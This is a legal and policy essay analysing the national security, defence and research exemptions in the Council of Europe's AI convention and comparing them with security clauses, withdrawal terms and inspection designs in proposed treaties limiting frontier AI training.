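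The United States therefore could not ratify on the condition it attached to the Genocide Convention, that nothing in the treaty requires action its Constitution prohibits. The federal reservation in Article 33 would not achieve the same result, because it concerns which level of government may act, whereas *Reid v. Covert* was about what no level of government may do. Article 33 is closer to Senator Bricker's demand that treaties should give Congress no new powers. It is also a fairly precise kind of domestic-law reservation. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) states that any variation must rest on the federation's constitution or other fundamental principles on the division of powers, and other governments can look these up.

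Other parts of the convention also refer to domestic law. For example, parties must provide remedies "consistent with" their domestic legal systems. A network of national human rights institutions complained that such phrases undermine common standards. The explanatory report states that the phrases do not excuse a party from its international duties, and that domestic law matters only where it protects human rights better than international law does. Although the report is not an authoritative interpretation, Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, considers it a legitimate aid to interpretation because the negotiators prepared it alongside the text. A party that used these phrases to put its own law first would therefore have a weak case.

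Article 3(1)(b) gives a government worried about constitutional limits on regulating companies an easier option. The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main duties or by "other appropriate measures". Those measures can be voluntary, according to the explanatory report.

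Three signatories have made such declarations. Norway will apply the main duties to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not name any, so its future treaty partners know little about what it will do. A party may amend its declaration at any time, whereas it could not normally add a reservation after ratifying. A government could therefore promise strict rules for companies, then switch to voluntary commitments after an election, as long as it still addressed the risks in line with the convention's object and purpose.

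### What article 3 leaves out

Under article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This scope exclusion is available to every party, so none needs a reservation for security work. A party may still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as officials.

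The words "related to" make the exemption broad, because a system can be related to national security without being necessary or even very useful for it. In a draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December 2023, a few months before the negotiations ended, the option closest to the final text was narrower. It covered AI used "to protect essential national security interests", and only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final text drops "essential", loosens the required link to security and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that".

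The last change makes it unclear what happens when a party breaks international law. Suppose State A's intelligence agency uses AI to spy on opposition politicians, in violation of A's human rights obligations. If lawful conduct is a condition of the exemption, A loses the exemption and has to apply the convention to the system. If the phrase merely records what the parties expect of each other, A has violated its human rights treaties but not this convention. The explanatory report says that security activities "must nevertheless" comply with international law, but that would be true on either reading. The move away from "if" favours the second reading. The first is still arguable, because the phrase would otherwise add nothing to A's existing obligations.

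Article 3(4) places "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention without qualification. According to the explanatory report, the drafters took the words from the Council of Europe's statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work, and did not mean to imply that military AI is exempt from international law. The statute explains the wording but does less to justify the exclusion. Babická and Giacomin point out in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that the European Convention on Human Rights was also drawn up within the Council of Europe, yet it applies in wartime unless a state derogates from it.

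Article 3(3) matters for AI companies because it exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must still exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research. According to the explanatory report, once a developer releases a system, the convention should in principle cover its design and development too. Babická and Giacomin object that the exemption lets developers build a harmful system before anyone checks it, and that the text does not explain how to recognise a test that could do harm.

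### Is the security exemption self-judging?

On its wording, article 3(2) is not self-judging. It lacks a phrase such as "it considers", which the drafters used in article 16(4) to require each party to assess the need for a ban on uses of AI that "it considers" incompatible with human rights. The negotiators also did not adopt a self-judging option in the December 2023 draft, which would have protected measures that a party "determines are necessary" for its national security. An outsider may therefore ask whether an activity really relates to a party's national security, and that party's own opinion does not settle the question.

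Rejecting the self-judging option still left the exemption broad. Under that option, A would at least have had to decide that its measure was necessary, and good-faith review might have caught a dishonest decision. Article 3(2) has no necessity requirement, so a tribunal could review A's claim in full and still find that almost anything an intelligence agency does is related to national security.

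No tribunal can hear such a case unless the parties to the dispute agree. Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They can turn to the Conference of the Parties, where every party has a seat, but its role in disputes is only consultative. It can also recommend how to interpret the convention. The parties should take its recommendations into account in good faith but are not bound by them.

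State B might not know there was anything to dispute. A party that derogates from the European Convention on Human Rights must explain what it has done and why, but a party to the AI convention can use the national security exemption in article 3(2) without telling anyone. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, noted that the convention's reporting duty does not extend to this exemption. Each party must also set up an independent body to oversee compliance, but that body has no duty to examine activities that the party may exempt from the convention.

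People affected by an AI system used for national security may have better options than other governments do. Article 21 preserves their existing rights, so someone in a Council of Europe state could still bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights. The court would consider whether the interference with their rights had a basis in law and was proportionate. Because it would be applying the European Convention on Human Rights, it could not order a government to carry out risk assessments under the AI convention.

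### Three systems under the convention

Suppose State A is a party to the convention and has three AI systems within its territory. An intelligence agency uses one to screen travellers' messages for links to terrorism, and an army uses another to select targets. A private laboratory built the third, which finds flaws in software, and sells it to the government and to ordinary customers.

| Use of AI | Provision | Must A apply the convention's main duties? |
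|---|---|---|
| The agency screens travellers' messages | 3(2) | No |
| The police use the same model to investigate burglaries | 3(1)(a) | Yes |
| The army selects targets | 3(4) | No |
| The laboratory tests its unreleased cyber model on its own computers | 3(3) | No, if the tests cannot affect people's rights |
| The agency uses the cyber model to spy on a hostile state | 3(2) | No |
| A public hospital uses it to check the security of patient records | 3(1)(a) | Yes |
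| A bank uses it to check customer accounts for weaknesses | 3(1)(b) | Only if A's declaration applies them to companies, though A must address the risks in some way |

The screening model is difficult to classify when intelligence work and policing overlap. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers ordinary law enforcement, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. A terrorism investigation could therefore be covered or exempt. If the screening falls under article 3(2), a traveller whom the model wrongly flags has no claim under the convention to the records needed to contest the decision, though A's other human rights obligations might still require A to provide them.

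The targeting system is the easiest to classify. The laws of war still apply to it, but the AI convention does not, even if A would like it to. A could follow the convention's principles as a matter of policy. It is less clear how far "matters relating to national defence" extends beyond weapons. The December draft exempted only AI "used for purposes pertaining to national defence". A could argue that the final wording also exempts software that ranks army recruits, although discrimination in hiring is one of the issues the convention ordinarily addresses.

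The laboratory's cyber model is dual-use. According to the explanatory report, the convention covers dual-use systems insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security, so the agency's contract does not exempt the hospital or the bank. But because they all use the same model, A might claim that any document describing how well the model breaks into networks is related to national security. The loose wording of article 3(2) makes this easier to argue. The better reading treats the activities separately, so A need not assess the agency's spying under the convention but must deal with the risks of the commercial release. A could still keep sensitive details out of what it publishes.

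### How the exemptions got into the text

It is hard to establish which governments asked for what. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, citing the news site Euractiv, reported that the United States had asked for a closed drafting group so that countries' positions would not become public. The Council of Europe told Stoyanova in 2025 that the preparatory papers, including individual states' positions, were still closed. She adds that the organisation has long kept its negotiations confidential. This secrecy creates a legal problem, because other parties would want to consult the drafting history in a dispute over a phrase such as "with the understanding that".

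According to media reports of leaked negotiating positions, cited by Babická and Giacomin, the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel wanted to limit the convention to public authorities and those acting for them. The compromise was article 3(1)(b). Babická and Giacomin also write that the European Commission lobbied to explicitly exclude AI developed exclusively for national security and defence, in line with EU law. The demand for security exemptions was therefore at least partly European.

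Civil society groups nevertheless directed some of their criticism at the United States. In a letter to then secretary of state Antony Blinken, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, they suggested that the country take its own exception to any provision incompatible with American law, and not "ask every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards". The negotiators instead banned almost all reservations and gave every party the same exemption.

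The reservation that critics suggested would have had advantages. It would have applied only to the United States and the states dealing with it, other governments could have objected to it, and everyone could have read it. But it would probably have been broad, and the United States might have preferred not to join. A common exemption also satisfies both senses of consent more easily, but it is available even to governments that would have joined without it.

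### The critics and the governments' answer

CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper by the body that represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, proposed two alternatives. The convention could leave out national security, so that national courts would weigh it against human rights as they already do, or it could treat national security as a ground for restricting rights, provided the restriction had a clear legal basis and was necessary and proportionate. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that civil society groups warned the proposed exemptions could help authoritarian governments.

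Official bodies made similar criticisms. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights wanted any exemption to be necessary and proportionate, and the network of national human rights institutions warned of a gap in protection. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of parliament, called the national security exemption "completely unjustified". She proposed deleting the separate defence clause and letting parties restrict the convention only if their AI activities were "necessary" to protect national security or defence. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) debated her report and adopted its opinion on 18 April 2024, according to PACE's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). The governments adopted the convention a month later without either change.

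Her necessity test would have been an improvement, but it applies to the AI activity when it should apply to the exemption. State A may well need to screen travellers for terrorists without needing to skip a discrimination assessment of the model. CINGO's second alternative is better on this point because it applies the test to the restriction.

The governments respond in the explanatory report by pointing out that human rights treaties already cover national security and require any interference with rights to have a legal basis and, where the treaty so provides, to be necessary and proportionate. The convention is not meant to create new human rights, so on this view an exempted agency must still respect all the rights it had to respect before.

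This is a fair reply to the claim that the convention legalises abusive surveillance, but it is less convincing for states outside Europe. As CINGO noted, the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Mexico. Many states outside Europe have accepted the UN covenant on civil and political rights, but the United States attached substantial conditions to its acceptance, and no international court with binding powers enforces the covenant.

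The reply also leaves out the convention's main addition to existing rights, which is a set of procedural duties to keep records, assess risks, test systems where appropriate and give people enough information to complain. These duties matter most for secret systems, because the people affected cannot see what is being done to them. Governments have reason to fear that the records would reveal their methods, but they could limit who sees the records. Ævarsdóttir pointed to a 2018 protocol on data protection that covers national security while allowing exceptions, so governments had already negotiated a less sweeping approach.

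The exemption also covers one of the convention's main concerns, the use of AI for repression. The preamble opposes such use, including through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". Intelligence agencies are among the bodies most capable of this surveillance, and a government that uses AI against dissidents is likely to say it is protecting national security.

Parties could narrow the gap themselves. Babická and Giacomin urge them to rely on article 3(2) only when they can still guarantee respect for human rights, and to apply the convention to research and defence as far as possible. None of the declarations made by October 2026 included such a commitment.

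### The exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The EU intends to carry out the convention through its AI Act, a 2024 law that binds companies directly. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems insofar as companies or governments supply or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not affect member states' powers over national security.

For a product with several uses, the word "exclusively" makes this exclusion clearer than the convention's. If the laboratory sold its cyber model in the EU, the Act could still cover the version it sold to banks, even if an intelligence agency had bought the same model. Disputes over the exclusion can also reach the EU's Court of Justice, whose rulings bind the member states, while the convention has no equivalent court.

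For work done purely for national security, the two texts have much the same effect. A proposed EU decision on the convention, reproduced by EUmonitor, describes activities related to national security as "excluded from the scope". The EU could concede little on national security anyway, because its founding treaties leave that field to the member states, none of which had signed the convention separately by October 2026.

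## What exemptions would do to a treaty limiting frontier AI

The Council of Europe's convention protects people from particular uses of AI, so it can exempt armies and intelligence agencies and still do some good. Exemptions would do more damage to a treaty limiting frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), because it would aim to stop anyone from building certain systems, and a single exempt laboratory could defeat it. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted several, and the United States and China have begun to talk.

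### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

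These US-China understandings are probably political commitments with no binding force. An agreement can be binding without being called a treaty, as the International Court of Justice held in 1994 about the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain. But states that mean to create legal duties usually agree on one text first, and in September the two governments issued separate statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet "by November 2026", and Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026". The evidence for a binding agreement in November is even weaker, since the public knows of that understanding mainly from Bessent's account in a television interview. Neither government appears to have published anything more formal by early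 December.

Commitments like these need no exemptions. The sentences announcing the incident channel do not define an incident, so each government can decide what to report. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Still, it is encouraging that the two governments discussed military AI at all.

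The White House's accord with AI companies is not a treaty, because only one party is a state. The International Court of Justice held in 1952 that Iran's contract with a British oil company was not a treaty with Britain. Similarly, an American company's promise to the White House gives China no right to insist that the company keep it.

### The 2025 draft and its limits

The most detailed draft of a binding treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) likely to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the institute's researchers propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer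 performs, and has these main limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is slightly less than some leading models of 2025 used.
- Nobody may add more than 10²³ operations of further training to a model that existed before the treaty.
- Training runs above 10²² operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.
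- Parties must prevent research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

The draft contains no security exemption from these limits, so they would bind a defence ministry as much as a company. Instead, its inspection rules include protections for secrets. Under article VII, sites sensitive for national security may have more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training facility. This resembles managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though the draft leaves most of the details to annexes that do not yet exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that other parties may think it unfair if some sites get lighter checks.

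The voting rules favor the two leading powers. A challenge inspection requires consensus in an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory without giving a reason, which amounts to a self-judging exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires a vote to stop an inspection. Continuous monitoring of declared sites would not need a vote each time, but challenge inspections are meant to find undeclared sites.

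Smaller parties would have their own reasons to want exemptions. The draft's technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, so any French or Indian secret that inspectors recorded would reach both. The Council can also amend the treaty by consensus of its members, without the other parties' approval. Those parties would have accepted this procedure when they joined, but without knowing what obligations later amendments might impose on them.

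The draft has no article on reservations, so the Vienna Convention's default rules would apply, and a party could try to ratify subject to its whole constitution. The other parties would then have to argue about whether that reservation was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Negotiators could avoid this dispute by including a ban on reservations like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

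### Leaving a treaty on AI

Article XV of the draft uses the familiar supreme-interests clause but requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state must remove its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or make them permanently inoperable, under the coalition's supervision. This requirement, for which Scher and colleagues found no close precedent, is meant to stop a state from building up its capacity as a party and then leaving to use it.

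The clause is compatible with consent, because the state accepts it on joining and must perform it while still a party. Enforcing it is harder, because a government that has decided to build superintelligence might keep its chips, much as North Korea kept its plutonium. The draft allows other parties to respond with "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes, even after the state has left. The treaty's permission alone cannot make a strike on a former party lawful. The draft also appeals to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that a training run is one.

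*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a shorter and looser arrangement. It assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to a limit on training. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A party could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events, without giving up any chips.

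The four months are based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. A state outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and Finke wants the parties to have time to respond. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Finke also suggests that an outsider's progress could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the parties would have foreseen this change when they wrote the withdrawal clause.

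These exit terms affect how much a government will want an exemption. If a state must give up all its advanced chips when it leaves, it has a strong reason to want an exemption that lets it keep them and stay in the treaty. Under Finke's terms, a worried government could leave within four months, so it has less reason to insist on an exemption. Negotiators who make withdrawal difficult should therefore expect harder bargaining over security clauses, and should be stricter about their wording.

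The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would require developers above a threshold to pass audits of their models, security and management, rather than ban training above a fixed size. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The security problem here is who does the auditing. The paper cites research suggesting that an institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. If so, the other parties would have to accept that institute's results, and State A's own institute would in effect judge A's most secret models even though the treaty contained no exemption for them.

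### The case against any such treaty

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, while arms control suits weapons that can be counted. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to cheat, while American courts and agencies would make American companies obey. They add that China would gain from any rule that slowed everyone down, because it is behind. They want the United States to deny China and its allies access to chips and chip-making tools, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

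Dodge and Hochberg's claim that inspectors cannot monitor the inputs to AI is hard to reconcile with this remedy. If the United States can control where advanced chips go, inspectors can probably count many of them too. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that smugglers already evade the export controls and, more convincingly, that counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart concluded that inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but that most of the other methods they studied needed years of development.

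The worry about unequal obedience is serious, but American law is less one-sided than the argument implies. For example, the President can refuse chemical weapons inspections. The worry is most convincing as an objection to a treaty with a self-judging security exemption. A government that respects the law would hesitate to use the exemption for an ordinary commercial model, while an unscrupulous one could use it freely without having to cheat.

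### Why a general security exemption could swallow the treaty

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, an American AI company, demanding that it treat its newest models as subject to export controls. Dodge and Hochberg describe the letter as very vague because it did not make clear whether the controls covered the models themselves, their use or both. In response, Anthropic withdrew two models, Mythos and Fable, from public release. It had disclosed in April that a preview of Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Later versions of both models have come out, but the episode shows how quickly a government can start treating a commercial product as a security asset.

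A model powerful enough to need an international limit is also likely to be good at hacking, intelligence analysis and weapons research. If the treaty excludes AI activities "related to" national security, as the Council of Europe's convention does, a state could claim the exclusion for almost any frontier model, including one that a private company trained for private customers.

The word "necessary" would limit the use of an exemption less than it does in other treaties. Dodge and Hochberg argue that no state can be a great power without its own cutting-edge AI. A government that believes this will see the limit itself as a threat to its essential security, and can sincerely claim that exceeding it is necessary. If the clause is self-judging, good-faith review offers little protection, because the government believes its own claim. The exemption would then release a party from the treaty's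 central duty whenever the party believed its security required exceeding the limit.

One argument for an exemption is that no major power would join without it, and that a treaty with a large gap is better than none. The American nuclear exclusion and the security exemptions in the Council of Europe's convention are some evidence for the first claim. Scher and colleagues also expect states with substantial military resources to join only if the treaty serves their security interests.

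A government may want an exemption either to keep secrets at a site where it is obeying the treaty or to keep doing what the treaty limits. Inspection rules can protect those secrets. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which protects military secrets but does not let anyone keep nerve gas for national security. The comparison is imperfect, because those governments had come to regard chemical weapons as dispensable and do not think of AI that way. If they insist on building the strongest models for their armed forces, they do not yet want the limit, and an exemption would only conceal this.

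A treaty that restricted only companies might still slow the commercial race, but it might also push the most dangerous work into military laboratories, where outsiders would see less of it. If governments cannot agree to stop military development, it would be more honest to write a fixed allowance into the text, such as one military training run a year up to a stated size. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly limited each navy's warships. Other parties could judge such an allowance before accepting it, which they cannot do when an exemption's size depends on one government's later opinion.

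### Which American constitutional claims are real

The United States is the most likely to make a domestic-law reservation, given its record, though several other governments might. It would again cite *Reid v. Covert* for the principle that a treaty cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids. But to justify a reservation, it would have to show that a particular treaty duty conflicts with a particular constitutional right.

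Speech is the best candidate for a domestic-law exemption. Article VIII of the 2025 draft requires each party to stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited research. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, have a weaker claim to protection, since people mostly use them to run the model and can hardly read them. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects them.

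Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law as a precedent for secrecy. Under that law, some information about atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. They concede that the rule's constitutionality is unresolved. In 1979 the government got a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing general machine learning research would reach much further than that order, because so much of the research has civilian uses, and an ordinary statute cannot remove the resulting conflict with the Constitution.

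A limit on training runs is easier to defend because it restricts what companies do with their computers, regardless of what the model will output. Developers might argue that training a model is a way of producing speech, but a reservation to this limit would be hard to justify and would probably defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

A reservation for publications would be narrower, but it could still damage the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and could be trained without approval. The treaty is meant to slow this trend by restricting research. If American researchers could publish everything, much of the trend might continue in every country.

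Legislation can solve most of the problems raised by searches of data centres. American regulators already keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Congress could require companies to accept inspectors as a condition of running a large cluster, and it could provide for warrants, as it did for chemical plants.

Challenge inspections are harder. The draft requires access within 24 hours, much sooner than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It also lets foreign officials inspect any person leaving the site, which the convention forbids. If a foreign government suspected that an office building contained hidden chips, an American court might well refuse to allow searches of everyone who walked out. The draft has no provision for constitutional rules on searches, but negotiators could borrow the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

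The last claim concerns privately owned chips, which the Fifth Amendment lets the government take for public use if it pays just compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest using this power to bring chips into monitored sites, although in most cases owners could keep their chips and only accept monitoring. The government would owe the most if the United States withdrew from the treaty and had to export or disable every large cluster in the country. That cost would be a strong political reason not to withdraw, but it is not a constitutional conflict.

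| Claim | Duty at issue | Can legislation solve it? | Does it support a reservation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Stop publication of prohibited research | No, if the ban is broad | Yes, for publication only, though it may weaken the treaty |
| Speech | Limit the size of training runs | Probably no conflict to solve | No |
| Searches | Admit inspectors to declared sites | Yes, through licences and warrants | No |
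| Searches | Allow fast inspections of suspected sites and of people leaving them | Only partly | Yes, if it offers alternatives to the refused search |
| Takings | Move, monitor or disable chips | Yes, by paying compensation | No |

The real conflicts would justify only two short reservations, each naming one treaty article and one constitutional right. A reservation for the Constitution as a whole would be too broad, because it would also cover claims that Congress could settle by passing a licensing law or paying compensation.

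### A hundred sites, thirty of them secret

Suppose State A joins a treaty with the limits in the 2025 draft. The state has 100 computing sites large enough to fall under the treaty and calls 30 of them security sites. Some of those 30 belong to the army or the intelligence services, and others to companies with government contracts.

The 30 exempt sites could contain most of A's chips, so the treaty could cover much less than 70 per cent of A's computing. Even one exempt site might be enough to train a banned model. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, a site with 10,000 of these chips would reach it in about 28 hours, and in a year could train a model with about 300 times that much computation.

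The negotiators consider three designs. The first is a self-judging exemption, which lets a party take any action it considers necessary for its essential security. The second is a closed list of sites under managed access. A names its 30 sites when it joins, in an annex that only the parties can read. The limits apply at those sites, but inspectors work under agreed restrictions, and A needs the other parties' approval to add a site. The third has no special sites. The limits and inspections apply to all 100 sites, and secrecy rules control what inspectors may record, take away and share.

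| Test | Self-judging exemption | Closed list under managed access | Secrecy rules with limits intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: do partners know in advance what A is holding back? | No | Yes, 30 named sites | Yes, certain kinds of information |
| Acceptance: have partners agreed to it? | To the clause, but not to A's 30 sites | To the clause and the list | To the rules |
| Precision: can it grow without their agreement? | Yes, to all 100 sites | Not in sites, though the 30 could get bigger | Not if the text defines what A may hide |
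| Reciprocity: what may partners do? | Exempt as many sites as they like | Negotiate lists of their own | Use the same rules at every site |
| Protected core: which duties survive? | Perhaps none | The training limits | The limits and full verification |
| Review: what can others check? | At most A's good faith | Whether a site is listed and whether inspectors saw enough | Whether inspectors could verify compliance |

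The self-judging exemption fails nearly every test. It is formally reciprocal, but State B would only add to the secret computing if it exempted 30 sites of its own in response.

A broad constitutional reservation would make this worse. The security exemption would exclude the 30 secret sites, and the reservation could block inspections at the 70 commercial sites, where private owners have constitutional rights. A might then be a party to the treaty without having to accept any inspections.

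The secrecy rules work best in theory, but they depend on technology that is only partly ready. Inspectors would have to confirm that a military site is not training a large model, without learning what else the site is doing. One method in Scher and Thiergart's report is to rerun a sample of the site's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such data centre exists yet. Another is to limit the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group can run existing models but the groups cannot combine to train a new one. On the figures above, a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months, so a treaty with a limit that low would need smaller groups or further checks.

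The 2025 draft requires chips to stay switched off at sites that inspectors cannot verify. This rule protects the limit, but few armed forces would accept it for 30 working sites.

The closed list is therefore probably the best design for now, if its terms are strict. It should state how many chips each site holds, so that A cannot move its largest projects into the 30. A company's site should not qualify merely because the company has a defence contract. If A restricts an inspection, it should have to address any remaining suspicion in another way, as the chemical weapons rules require. The parties could also agree to shorten the list as verification improves, moving gradually towards the third design.

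Even a strict list would fail the test of review if a state could veto inspections of secret sites it had left off the list, as the United States and China could under the 2025 draft. It would be much safer to let inspections proceed unless a large majority of the parties, excluding the suspected state, votes to stop them.
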